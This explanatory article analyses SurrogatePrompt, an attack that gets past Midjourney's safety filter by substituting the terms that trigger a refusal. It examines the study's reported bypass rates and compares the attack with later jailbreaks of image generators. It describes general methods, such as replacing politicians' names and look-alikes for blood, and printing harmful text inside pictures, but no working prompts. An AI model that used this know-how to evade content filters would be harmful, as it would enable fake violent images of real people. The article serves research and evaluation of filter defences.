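# SurrogatePrompt: getting past text-to-image safety filters by replacing sensitive terms

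## How image services screen requests

SurrogatePrompt is a method for getting a commercial image generator to draw pictures that its operator forbids. Zhongjie Ba and colleagues at Zhejiang University made it public in September 2023. The method takes a request that the service would refuse and replaces the part that triggers the refusal with other wording, relying on the image model to draw much the same picture. *SurrogatePrompt* (Ba, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88% of the attack prompts tried on Midjourney, a popular image service, got past its safety filter.

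Why so simple a manoeuvre could work depends on how these services make pictures, and on how they screened requests in 2023.

### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In 2023 the best-known text-to-image models were Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion.

A text-to-image model first uses a text encoder to convert the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. For example, "A puppy asleep on a rug" and "a young dog napping on a carpet" have similar embeddings even though they share hardly any words. A second part of the system then generates a new image rather than retrieving an existing one. In DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, whose designs are public, this part starts from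 random visual noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, using the embedding at every step to make the image fit the text.

The image generator works from the prompt's embedding rather than its words, so two prompts with similar embeddings tend to produce similar images, even if they use very different words.

The picture also contains much that the prompt never mentioned. The model learned from a huge number of captioned pictures, most of them from the internet, and it adds whatever usually appeared with the prompt's words in those pictures. In a mild example from The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), users of the original DALL-E found that "flight attendant" produced only women and "builder" only men. Sexual and violent material can appear in the same way, even when the prompt contains no explicit words.

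It is unclear how closely this account fits Midjourney in detail, because the company has not disclosed its design. Its founder, David Holz, said in 2023 that the company would not discuss the model publicly. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that the secrecy probably hid little and that the firms were likely "all using the same bag of tricks".

### Where a service can intervene

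An image service can block certain pictures before generation, inside the model, or after generation.

A prompt filter checks a request before the image model generates anything. If the filter refuses the request, it also saves the computation needed to make the picture. The filter may be a simple list of words or a language model that processes the whole sentence. Either way, it has to predict from the text what the image model would draw, and it can be wrong.

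A more fundamental approach is to change the model or its training data. Howe described one way to do this, which is to check every picture in the training set for sexualised content, then either remove all such pictures or balance the numbers of men and women in them. He called this expensive and slow. It can also have side effects. When OpenAI filtered the training data for an earlier version of DALL-E 2, the model began to draw women less often. OpenAI said the filter had removed more pictures of women because those in the data were more likely to look sexualised.

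An image filter checks pictures that users upload as a starting point or that the model has just made. Its advantage is that it judges the picture itself. But the operator has already used computing power to make a generated picture by the time the filter checks it, and the filter still has to recognise what is wrong with the picture.

Services can combine all of these. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) reports that Runway, which makes video generators, filters its training data, trains the model further to avoid certain kinds of content, and scans both what users submit and what the model produces. In Runway's tests of live video, the input check stopped the worst material. Borderline requests were more likely to pass, and some briefly showed forbidden content before the output check cut the stream. Prompt filters are weakest against requests like these, where acceptable wording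 produces a forbidden image.

In 2023, by Howe's account, the image companies relied heavily on the cheapest and quickest option: "They lock down the prompts."

### Midjourney's banned words

Until May 2023, Midjourney filtered prompts with a list of banned words, which included sexual and violent terms and the names of some religious and political figures. Midjourney refused any prompt that contained a listed word, and users who repeatedly submitted such prompts risked losing their accounts.

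PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn*, relaying an investigation by MIT Technology Review in February 2023, reported that the list also included ordinary medical terms such as "placenta", "fallopian tubes" and "cervix". Holz described the ban as a temporary way to limit violent and sexualised pictures while the company improved its technology. Midjourney's moderators monitored how people used particular words and what pictures resulted, and changed the list accordingly.

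Howe said this approach produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives", meaning that the filter refused many innocent requests and let many harmful ones through.

It was easy to find harmless requests that the services refused. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, wanted a cheerful picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies the organ, but Midjourney refused. It allowed "liver" and "kidney". It would also draw a stethoscope but not a speculum, a standard instrument in gynaecology. Debbie Nathan, who reported on these refusals for The Intercept, asked Midjourney and DALL-E 2 for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse, and both refused.

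After Midjourney refused a medical phrase, Rockwell made a trivial change to it and the filter accepted the new version. The resulting images showed nudity and injuries that had nothing to do with medical care. Nathan repeated the experiment and got worse images. Neither of them was trying to make pornography or gore. The disturbing content came from associations in the model, and Midjourney's blocklist was a stopgap for a problem it had not yet fixed there.

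A word list makes both kinds of error because it checks for particular words, while the rule it is meant to enforce concerns what a picture shows. A word can have many uses, and almost any scene can be described in different words. Howe compared blocking words to "whack-a-mole". A longer list does not solve the problem, since each new entry blocks some harmful prompts along with every harmless use of the word. In March 2023, after fabricated photographs of a politician's arrest had spread on social media, Midjourney blocked the word "arrest". This made one kind of fake harder to produce, but it also stopped people from using the word to illustrate a crime novel, and it did not block descriptions of the same scene that left the word out.

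### The AI moderator

Holz told The Intercept in April 2023 that Midjourney was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and would not depend on banned words. Midjourney made the change in early May, when it released version 5.1 of its image model. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, the new "AI moderator" replaced the word list for version 5 and older models as well. It assessed words in context, so harmless requests could include words that had been banned. A user could now request a portrait of a political leader but would still be refused a picture of that leader under arrest.

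Midjourney's moderator first ran a quick scan of each prompt. If the scan raised an alert, the user could object, and a more powerful AI system then reviewed the prompt. Midjourney called this review "quite expensive" and limited users to 25 objections a day, not counting those that succeeded. The company hoped to give people "an almost 100% chance of getting innocent prompts through".

This design handled false positives well but did much less about false negatives. The stronger system checked a prompt only when the quick scan had flagged it and the user had complained. A harmful prompt that the quick scan accepted went straight to the image model, and its author had no reason to appeal. Anyone attacking the prompt filter therefore had to get past only the quick scan. Midjourney had other defences, including automated checks on its output that human moderators reviewed, but it published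 little about how they worked.

Current services do far more screening. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks each request before it reaches the image model, and a second safety model that examines the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. When OpenAI tested the main version of the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, about 1.1% of them resulted in such a picture reaching the user. OpenAI announced a successor that November in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

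### The study and its target

The first version of the SurrogatePrompt paper appeared in September 2023, about four months after Midjourney introduced the AI moderator. Ba and his co-authors revised the paper and presented it in October 2024 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), a leading academic conference in computer security. The gap matters when interpreting the results because Midjourney's newest model was version 5.2 when the paper first appeared and version 6.1 by the time of the conference.

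Midjourney was an attractive target partly because it was popular, and a weakness in its filter would affect many people. It was also a closed service, so outsiders could use the model and its filters but could not inspect them. By contrast, anyone can download Stable Diffusion, study its embeddings directly, switch off its filter and run thousands of trials on a private machine. Midjourney had no programming interface through which other software could send requests. Instead, people typed commands to an automated account on the chat platform Discord and received four pictures for each prompt. That made large experiments laborious, and security researchers had largely left the service alone.

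Rockwell and others had already reworded prompts by hand to get past Midjourney's banned words, so Ba and colleagues' claim to have made the first prompt attack on Midjourney is too strong if taken literally. Their study added a systematic procedure that uses language models and image-captioning software to produce attack prompts in quantity, and it measures how often those prompts succeed.

In the study's threat model (its assumptions about the attacker), the attacker has an ordinary paid account and no inside knowledge. The attacker can submit prompts and see whether the service refuses or returns pictures, but cannot see the filter's rules, the model's internal numbers or the embedding of any prompt. The attacker therefore has to infer what the filter blocks from refusals and results. Midjourney warned users that they could lose access if they circumvented the filter to break its rules.

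These modest assumptions make a successful attack more worrying. An attack that needed a copy of the model would matter mainly to specialists, and an operator could guard against it by keeping the model secret, as Midjourney already did. But secrecy offers little protection if an ordinary subscriber can get forbidden pictures by rewording a request.

The experiments covered sexual content, violent content and false images of politicians, and some pictures combined these by showing political figures in violent scenes. The categories pose different problems for a filter. Nudity and bloodshed are visible in the finished picture, so an image filter has something to detect even when the prompt looked innocent. A fabricated photograph of a politician may show only people in suits shaking hands. To stop it, a filter would have to identify the people and judge whether the picture could mislead, and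 the pixels alone do not show whether the meeting took place.

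## The substitution method and its reported success rates

### Replacing what triggers the refusal

The attacker starts with a prompt that Midjourney has refused, called the source prompt, and chooses which part of it to replace. If Midjourney refuses the new version, the attacker tries another replacement. If Midjourney accepts it, the attacker still has to check the pictures, because wording mild enough to pass may be too mild to produce what the source prompt asked for.

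Comparing near-identical prompts helps to locate the trigger. In one pair, Midjourney gave only a warning for a violent scene with an anonymous figure but refused the same scene with a named politician. The violence was the same in both prompts, so the name must have caused the refusal.

Ba and colleagues wrote some of the replacements themselves, got others by questioning ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), and took the rest from Midjourney's own image-captioning tool, which writes descriptions of pictures that users upload. They had noticed that Midjourney's filter seemed more lenient towards text that Midjourney had generated. They also used Midjourney to make more pictures from those the attack had already produced, which increased the number of pictures but did not affect how often prompts passed the filter.

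The equipment was modest: a personal laptop and a Midjourney subscription at $30 a month.

### Four measures of success

The researchers report four kinds of results, which differ widely. The bypass rate is the share of attack prompts that get through the filter, regardless of what the pictures show. The second result is the share of pictures that an automatic classifier labels unsafe. The third applies to attempts to make fake pictures of politicians, and is the share of pictures that are unsafe and also resemble the intended person. For the fourth, two people looked at a sample of pictures and reported how many they considered harmful.

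Research on text models shows how much a reported success rate can depend on the definition of success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three chatbots. One attack translated forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, in which the chatbots had presumably had little safety training. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one chatbot and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A bypass rate can overstate success in the same way, since an accepted prompt may produce a harmless picture.

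Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if both estimate the same quantity and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked) reliably detects the harm in question. By that standard, SurrogatePrompt's 88% bypass rate is comparable only with other bypass rates measured on similar requests.

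### How Midjourney treated ordinary forbidden prompts

Before trying substitution, the researchers checked whether Midjourney's filter worked. Midjourney rejected all 30 sexual prompts they took from an online forum. They also tried 24 prompts from SneakyPrompt, an earlier automated attack designed for other image models. Five passed the filter, but none of them produced a forbidden picture.

Without any substitution, Midjourney rejected only 12 of 60 violent prompts from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated pictures. It flagged another 26 with a warning, which the user could appeal, and eventually accepted all of them.

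Midjourney was stricter when a prompt combined violence with a politician. It refused all such source prompts in the main test. The researchers then reworded these prompts to sound less threatening while keeping the sensitive terms, and tried 12 versions covering four politicians and three violent elements (a gun, a blade and blood). Midjourney accepted one version, issued warnings for six and refused five. These 12 prompts are the best baseline in the study because they feature the same people and the same kinds of violence as the attack prompts.

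The filter was also inconsistent. According to a footnote in the first version of the paper, some plain requests for bloody pictures of American public figures passed without substitution. The method may therefore have contributed little to some of the successes in the main test.

### The test of 276 prompts

In the main test, on Midjourney 5.0, Ba and colleagues combined 23 replacement phrases with the same three violent elements and four politicians to make 276 prompts. The paper gives the number of prompts from each source and the percentage that passed, and the counts below are calculated from those figures.

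| Source of the replacement | Weapons prompts accepted | Blood prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 24 of 24 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| ChatGPT | 76 of 80 (95.0%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Midjourney's captioning tool | 60 of 80 (75.0%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| All sources | 160 of 184 (87.0%) | 50 of 92 (54.3%) |

The paper reports an overall rate of 88.0% for weapons, which would require 162 accepted prompts rather than 160. A simple average of the three percentages is 90.0%, so it does not explain this small discrepancy of one percentage point. The 54.3% reported for blood agrees with the counts. More importantly, the 88% in the paper's abstract covers only the weapons prompts. Across the whole test, Midjourney accepted 210 of 276 prompts, or about 76%.

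The captioning tool did worst in both categories, and almost all its blood prompts failed. These results fit poorly with the researchers' impression that the filter was lenient towards Midjourney's own text, and any leniency disappeared once the word for blood was added.

The researchers' own replacements succeeded every time, but there were only three of them, each repeated for every politician and violent element. The full test likewise contains 276 prompts but only 23 replacement phrases, and a phrase that passes with one politician and a gun will probably pass with the same politician and a blade. The results are therefore good evidence about those 23 phrases in 2023, but much weaker evidence about what share of new phrases would work.

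A more serious uncertainty is how the paper classifies prompts that drew a warning and then succeeded on appeal. Its three categories are prompts that passed without trouble, prompts that drew a warning, and prompts that Midjourney refused, either at once or after an appeal. It does not state which category includes successful appeals. Of the eight weapons prompts that the researchers had reworded without replacing the sensitive terms, Midjourney accepted one outright, issued warnings for five and refused two. If only outright passes count as successes, substitution raised the rate from one in eight to 87.0%, a large improvement. If successful appeals also count, the earlier rate could have been as high as 75%, in which case substitution added little.

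The researchers also ran a classifier on the pictures from this test, and it flagged 52.9% of the weapons pictures and 63.5% of the blood pictures as unsafe. These figures put rough limits on the attack success rate, the share of prompts that pass and also yield a harmful picture. If the classifier's figures cover all the pictures from accepted prompts, the attack success rate was at least 46% for weapons (52.9% of 87.0%) and at least about 35% for blood. The true rates could be anywhere between these minimums and the bypass rates, because each prompt produces four pictures and an attacker needs only one to be usable.

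### The 14,400 pictures

To measure how reliably accepted prompts produce harmful pictures, the researchers generated 400 pictures from each of 24 weapons prompts and 12 blood prompts, 14,400 in all. They already knew these prompts passed the filter, so the results cover only what happens after a successful bypass and are higher than an attacker starting from scratch could expect.

The blood prompts also differed from those in the main test. The earlier wording had often produced pictures without gore (for one politician, the classifier flagged only 27.3%), so the researchers replaced another part of each prompt. The 54.3% bypass rate and the picture results for blood therefore come from different prompts, and multiplying them would be meaningless.

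The Q16 classifier labelled 81.0% of the weapons pictures unsafe. The researchers then used ArcFace, a face-recognition model, to score how closely each face matched the politician's. In 38.4% of the weapons pictures, the image was labelled unsafe and the face scored above 0.5 for similarity. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises that share to 79.0%. The paper does not test which cut-off better reflects whether viewers would recognise the politician.

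For blood, Q16 labelled 65.1% of the pictures unsafe, and 19.5% were both unsafe and above the stricter cut-off for resemblance. The rates behind these averages varied widely. One replacement from the captioning tool gave unsafe pictures of two politicians about 95% of the time, but 8.8% and 6.0% of the time for the other two. Ba and colleagues explain that this replacement required a drastic change in the person's appearance, which was hard for Midjourney to combine with some faces. The study included only four politicians, too few to tell which result is more typical.

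The setting made less difference. For one politician shown with a gun, the researchers tried three backgrounds besides the one in the main experiment, and Q16 classified between 92.0% and 99.0% of the pictures as unsafe.

Some of the averages in the first version of the paper do not match the figures they summarise. The twelve results for blood average about 68%, but the paper gives 65.1%. The four results for different backgrounds average about 94%, but the paper gives 91.3%. The errors are small and do not all overstate the attack's success, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

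### What the human checkers found

The two checkers labeled far fewer pictures harmful than the Q16 classifier did. They labeled 52% and 51% of the weapons pictures harmful, compared with Q16's 81.0%, and 27% and 31% of the blood pictures, compared with Q16's 65.1%.

Part of the explanation may be that Q16 uses a different criterion, which is whether a picture is "morally negative". That category covers degradation and inequality as well as physical harm, so a gloomy, menacing scene could qualify even if nobody in it is armed or bleeding.

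Q16 is also unreliable on violence in general. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on AI-generated violent images, where its F1 score was 0.612. The F1 score penalises both missed images and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. *SafeVision* (2025), which compares Q16 with newer classifiers, found that it correctly classified 67.0% of images in a weapons collection and 63.9% in a violence collection, but only 13.9% in a collection of gunmen. Q16's errors in those collections were mostly missed harmful images, while on the SurrogatePrompt pictures it flagged far more than the human checkers did. Because its errors run in both directions, simply scaling down the 81.0% would not correct it.

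The human-checked figures also have weaknesses. Both checkers helped write the paper, and each judged only 20 pictures per category. The percentages must be averages over several batches, because 52% of 20 is not a whole number. If a checker calls 10 of the 20 pictures in a single batch harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A later study, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), used human labels for 250 images from each type of prompt. Its annotators found problematic violent content in 89.2% of the images from gore-related prompts.

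The near-identical totals of 52% and 51% also don't show that the two authors agreed, because each could have called about half the pictures harmful while disagreeing about many of them. Qu and colleagues also had three of their paper's authors annotate images. The three had written definitions to follow, but their agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

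People from outside the field might also have judged the images differently. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compares experts' safety ratings with those of a demographically varied group. Disagreement was lower for sexual and violent images than for images reflecting social bias, but the experts still rated some violent images unsafe that the varied group considered safe. If the same holds for the SurrogatePrompt images, the reported success rates for that method could be somewhat high.

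Even so, the human judgements are probably the better measure of harm, since they at least come from people who looked at the pictures with the study's categories in mind. They suggest that about half the weapons pictures and fewer than a third of the blood pictures were harmful, even though every prompt had passed the filter.

### Sexual content, a newer version and other services

The test on sexual content used only seven prompts, all of which passed the filter, for a bypass rate of 100%. The share of pictures that both of the study's detectors flagged as sexual ranged from 0% to 35%, depending on the prompt, so a prompt could pass the filter without producing any picture that both detectors flagged.

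Ba and colleagues repeated some of their tests on Midjourney 5.2. The prompts for fake pictures of politicians worked as before. The sexual prompts still produced forbidden pictures, but less often, and the pictures tended to look more like cartoons. The paper gives no success rates for the newer version.

On OpenAI's DALL·E 2, the political prompts produced tense and disturbing scenes without the politicians. The researchers tried simpler prompts to find out why, and concluded that OpenAI had removed identifiable public figures and weapons from the training data. A model cannot draw a face it never learned, even if substitution gets the request past a filter. The attack therefore only partly worked on DALL·E 2, producing disturbing images without the political deception.

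The researchers also found the weakness in DreamStudio, Stability AI's web service for making images. Stability AI's staff reproduced the problem using prompts and examples the researchers sent. This is the only result in the study that a service's operator confirmed.

Some independent evidence suggests that Midjourney remained easy to misuse for political pictures. In March 2024, about six months after the SurrogatePrompt paper first appeared, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tested several image generators with requests for misleading election pictures, half about candidates and half about voting. Midjourney did worst, failing to prevent such pictures in 65% of the test runs. The requests differed from those in the SurrogatePrompt study, so this figure cannot confirm any of the study's percentages.

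## Why substitution works, and how it compares with other attacks

### The argument in four premises

An attack prompt must satisfy the prompt filter and still lead the image model to a forbidden picture. Ba and colleagues explain how one piece of text can do both with an argument that comes down to four premises:

1. A prompt filter judges text by human notions of harm, because it learns from examples that people have marked as safe or unsafe.
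2. An image model learns its associations from captioned pictures, and nobody checks them.
3. Some wordings therefore count as safe for the filter and still lead the image model to a forbidden picture.
4. An ordinary user can find such wordings cheaply, without seeing inside the service.

The third premise describes the filter–generator gap, the difference between what a filter recognises in a request and what the image model draws from it. If the gap is real, blocking every known attack prompt would not close it.

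Ba and colleagues also describe the gap in terms of embeddings. They hypothesize that the filter's embedding of the prompt falls in a region the filter treats as harmless, while the image model's embedding of the same prompt falls in a region that model associates with forbidden pictures. This is plausible, but they could not check it on Midjourney, and other explanations also fit their results.

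### A service that forbids elephants

Suppose an image service forbids pictures of elephants, and a user asks for a huge grey animal with tusks and a trunk.

A word list containing "elephant" accepts a request that describes the animal by its trunk and tusks without naming it. The operator could add "trunk" and "tusks" to the list, but that would also block requests for tree trunks and walruses. A filter that reads the whole sentence should do better, since the description fits hardly anything else. The user can make the description vaguer, but each detail removed makes the image model more likely to draw another animal, such as a rhinoceros. A plain description that is clear enough for the image model is therefore usually clear enough for a competent filter.

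Now suppose the user asks for the procession at a temple festival in Kerala, in southern India. A filter that checks the meaning of the sentence will accept it, because the sentence is about a festival. But photographs of these processions often include decorated elephants, so the image model may well draw elephants. To refuse the request, the filter would need information about which pictures usually accompany such a caption. Ba and colleagues have this kind of case in mind.

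A different difficulty arises if the user asks for a grey sea cliff that the waves have worn into a thick, curving arch. The user gets a cliff, but cliffs of this shape can look very much like elephants. Whether the picture breaks the rule depends on whether the rule covers only elephants or anything a viewer might take for one, and this can't be settled by reading the prompt alone.

An image filter would probably catch the animal at the waterhole and the procession, because both pictures contain an elephant. It would have more trouble with the cliff, because a filter strict enough to block every coastal picture that viewers mistake for an elephant would also refuse innocent ones.

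### How well the premises hold

The contrast between the first two premises is too sharp. People also write the captions that image models learn from, and a filter built on a language model has learned from a huge amount of text as well as any safety labels. Midjourney has published little about its AI moderator, so the first premise may not describe the filter that the researchers attacked. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that a filter produces a verdict and an image model produces a picture, and that training a system for one task does not make it consistent with a system trained for the other.

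The second premise has better support. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) draws on earlier research into CLIP, which supplies the text encoder in many image models. That research found that CLIP treats a sentence rather like a bag of words and largely ignores negation, so a request for a savannah with no elephants is liable to produce elephants. A language-model filter could therefore interpret a prompt correctly and still accept one that leads to a forbidden picture, because the image model interprets it differently.

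In Ba and colleagues' own results, the plain word for blood often produced pictures without gore, and its replacements produced more gore. This doesn't fit well with their supposition that a good replacement has an embedding close to that of the term it replaces. If only closeness mattered, the original term should have done at least as well. Perhaps Midjourney had weakened its model's response to that word, or perhaps the rest of the prompt outweighed it.

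On the third premise, some prompts did pass the filter and produce harmful pictures, but the reason is less clear. A simpler explanation is that the filter was a weaker model than the image generator. Midjourney had to run its quick scan on every prompt, which gave it a reason to keep the scan lightweight, while the image model was its main product. If the filter was simply weaker, one that processed text better would have caught the attack prompts. Ba and colleagues partly accept this, since they also attribute the attack's success to an "imbalance of capabilities" between the two systems.

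The weapons test, which produced the 88% headline figure, favours the simpler explanation. Every prompt in it still contained both a reference to the politician and a word for the weapon. The replacement changed only the wording around the politician, so the forbidden combination was still there to detect. The filter seems to have accepted the prompts because the rest of the wording was pleasant.

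The sexual prompts fit the original argument better. In the final version of the paper, one everyday description with no special settings produced pictures that both detectors flagged as sexual 6.4% of the time. The text gave the filter little reason to refuse, but the pictures were sometimes more sexual than the text. The rate was low, though, and the two human checkers counted 5% and 0% of their samples as harmful.

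In the large test of blood pictures, Ba and colleagues replaced blood with things that resemble it, so a filter could have interpreted those requests correctly and still accepted them. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on current image services, describes the same difficulty in judging the pictures. When a picture contains something that resembles blood but the objects around it suggest an innocent explanation, whether it counts as violent depends on the service's policy and the viewer. The study's annotators agreed less about graphic violence (a chance-corrected score of 0.37) than about nudity (0.46 to 0.57).

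Weak filters only partly explain why these attacks work. Li and colleagues tested both a small text classifier and ShieldGemma, a filter built on a language model. The attack most similar to SurrogatePrompt in their tests was PGJ, which replaces a forbidden thing with something that looks similar. The classifier accepted 60.67% of PGJ's prompts, while ShieldGemma accepted 37.33%. However, two other attacks got past ShieldGemma more often than past the classifier.

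Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* that even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could not reliably detect their attack prompts from the text. Both models are far more capable than anything Midjourney could have used as a filter in 2023. The attack relies on metaphor, so the result does not carry over directly to SurrogatePrompt, but it counts against the idea that a more capable model checking the prompt text would be enough.

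### The gap in symbols

Li and colleagues formally defined the gap in August 2026. They write F for the prompt filter, G for the image model and H for the image filter. A prompt x produces a picture G(x), which reaches the user only if F accepts the prompt and H accepts the picture.

The attacker changes x into a new prompt, x′. Let c be a visual concept in the original request, such as an elephant. A_F(x, c) stands for how recognisable c is to the filter from prompt x, and A_G(x, c) for how recognisable it is to the image model. An ideal attack prompt satisfies two conditions:

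A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c)

A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

That is, the filter's recognition of the elephant falls sharply while the image model's stays about the same. The definition doesn't specify why the filter's recognition falls, so it covers both a weak filter and one that learned different associations. Neither condition includes H. A prompt can meet both conditions and still yield nothing, because the image filter may block the finished picture.

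Nobody outside a closed service can measure A_F or A_G, so Li and colleagues estimated them with public filters and CLIP. They used these estimates to build their own attack, FGD-Jail, and compared it with earlier attacks on 150 forbidden requests, of which 120 were sexual and the rest covered violence, politics, racial discrimination and deception. They paired the two filters with three versions of Stable Diffusion, and also tested a smaller sample on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

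Each cell below gives the bypass rate followed by the attack success rate. An attack succeeds if MHSC, an automatic classifier, flags the one picture made from the prompt. The first two columns of results use Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Attack | Small text classifier | ShieldGemma | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGJ | 60.67% / 22.00% | 37.33% / 14.67% | 77.78% / 2.22% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 34.00% / 2.00% | 59.33% / 8.67% | 93.33% / 0.00% |
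| SneakyPrompt | 33.33% / 13.33% | 32.67% / 3.33% | 82.22% / 8.89% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 2.67% / 2.67% | 32.00% / 30.00% | 100.00% / 0.00% |
| FGD-Jail | 75.33% / 42.67% | 49.33% / 26.00% | 93.33% / 22.22% |

Bypass rates are a poor guide to success. Divide-and-Conquer got past ShieldGemma more often than any other attack in the table, but fewer than one in six of its accepted prompts produced a flagged picture. Li and colleagues explain that such prompts keep enough of the text to pass the filter but lose the visual concept the image model needs.

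The stronger filter accepted fewer PGJ prompts, but the ones it accepted were about as likely to produce a flagged picture (between 36% and 39% did with either filter).

The gap also depends on the combination of filter and image model. MMA-Diffusion's prompts passed ShieldGemma 32% of the time, but their success rate was 30.00% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 7.33% with version 3.5. PGJ's success rate varied much less between image models, from 16.67% to 22.00% when the small classifier was the filter. This may be because PGJ uses ordinary descriptions, whereas MMA-Diffusion tunes its text to the internal workings of a particular model.

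The percentages for GPT-Image-2 imply a sample of 45 prompts. The service returned a picture for 35 of the PGJ prompts, and the classifier flagged one of those pictures. When the researchers made four pictures from each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them was flagged, PGJ's rate rose to 20%. An attacker who can keep trying is therefore more likely to succeed than the single-picture rate suggests.

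### Other ways to exploit the gap

The main families of attack differ in what the attacker needs. The query counts below for SneakyPrompt come from Ba and colleagues, and those for the metaphor and drawn-text attacks come from *TY=>0* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Xie and colleagues tested the metaphor attack on a task it wasn't designed for, so that count is only a rough guide.

| Family and example | General idea | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target |
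|---|---|---|---|
| Token search (SneakyPrompt) | Search for fragments of text that the filter misses and the image model still responds to | The service's replies | About 24 per prompt on DALL·E 2 |
| Optimisation with model access (MMA-Diffusion) | Use a model's internal calculations to tune the text | The internals of an image model | None, if the attacker tunes the prompt on another model |
| Splitting (Divide-and-Conquer) | Describe a forbidden scene as separate, innocent-looking parts | A language model | None while writing the prompt |
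| Perceptual substitution (PGJ) | Replace a forbidden thing with something that looks similar | A language model | None while writing the prompt |
| Metaphor (MJA) | Convey the forbidden thing through a figure of speech and its context | The service's replies and language models | About 22 to 25 rounds of revision |
| Drawn text (Typo) | Have the model write harmful text inside an otherwise ordinary picture | The service's replies and language models | About 2.4 per request |

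Zhang and colleagues illustrate metaphor with a party game in which a player must describe something without naming it. In their example, an aeroplane becomes "a flying steel giant that carries many people". This resembles the example of the elephant at the waterhole, except that the description is figurative and makes sense only in context.

SurrogatePrompt is a perceptual substitution attack, and Zhang and colleagues group it with attacks that replace or disguise sensitive words. The attacker needs an ordinary account and a chatbot. Ba and colleagues report bypass rates rather than query counts. An attacker choosing at random from their 276 test prompts would have needed about 1.3 attempts on average to get one accepted, but that figure excludes the work of finding the phrases and getting a usable picture.

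Of the six attacks named in the table, only SneakyPrompt appeared before SurrogatePrompt. It reached a success rate of 57.15% on DALL·E 2, but its published prompts failed on Midjourney. Ba and colleagues suggest that attacks of this kind exploit quirks of CLIP, which DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion use but Midjourney may not. SurrogatePrompt replaced the sensitive part with readable alternatives based on its meaning, so it did not depend on how a particular encoder responds to strange fragments. Its main novelties were this approach, the use of everyday tools to produce the alternatives, and an explanation of why they might work. PGJ, released in August 2024, developed the idea of visual similarity into a general method.

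### Results on current services

The fourth premise, that finding a working prompt takes little effort, was broadly true of Midjourney in 2023. Tests from 2026 give conflicting results on whether it still is.

Kharlapenko and colleagues first confirmed that they could reproduce SneakyPrompt and PGJ. On the open models for which the original papers reported results, SneakyPrompt succeeded 100% of the time and PGJ 96%. On DALL·E 3, both scored 0% when human reviewers checked for explicit female nudity. The PGJ test differed from the original method, which used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts. GPT-4 now refuses to do this, so the researchers used another model.

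Their own attack, RISE, searches for general strategies rather than individual prompts. After 2,500 calls to each service, it produced confirmed violations for 13.3% of further prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. Someone with a laptop and a monthly subscription could still attempt this, but it is much more involved than trying a few phrases by hand.

In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that most older attacks did badly on sexual content. On Gemini 3 Pro, Seedream 5.0 and Wan 2.5, SneakyPrompt, Divide-and-Conquer and the metaphor attack succeeded between 1% and 10% of the time, and MMA-Diffusion between 22% and 33%. Their own attack, which adapts to how each service refuses, succeeded between 61% and 92% of the time.

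Those last figures need some caution because the attack uses an automatic classifier to guide its search. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that this kind of search can produce pictures that trigger the classifier without breaking the service's rules. One earlier method they tested scored 100% by its own classifier and 0% by their stricter judge.

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, report very different results. They wrote prompts by hand and made 150 attempts with each type of attack on each service. A form of substitution did best, succeeding 69% to 74% of the time on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Hand-written prompts may be better than automated ones, but the definition of success probably accounts for much of the difference. Mustafa and colleagues judged success using existing safety classifiers and their own inspection,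 and some of their successes may resemble the elephant-shaped cliff, which a service's policy might allow. The paper also names its targets inconsistently, listing Stable Diffusion in the text but Grok in the results.

Attacks that request harmful text inside a picture have the highest success rates on current services. Xie and colleagues report rates of 91% to 97% on four commercial services, including GPT-Image-2. In a preliminary test, they asked a Gemini image model for the same harmful content as plain text and as text in a picture. It complied more often when asked for a picture, by an average of 43.8 percentage points.

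Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested a similar attack on seven models, with success rates of 42% to 91%. SneakyPrompt and Divide-and-Conquer succeeded 20% to 40% of the time, little better than the 19% to 34% for direct requests. The harm in these two studies comes from the content of the drawn text, such as instructions for a crime, so their success rates don't show whether drawing text works better than an attack that produces violent or sexual scenes.

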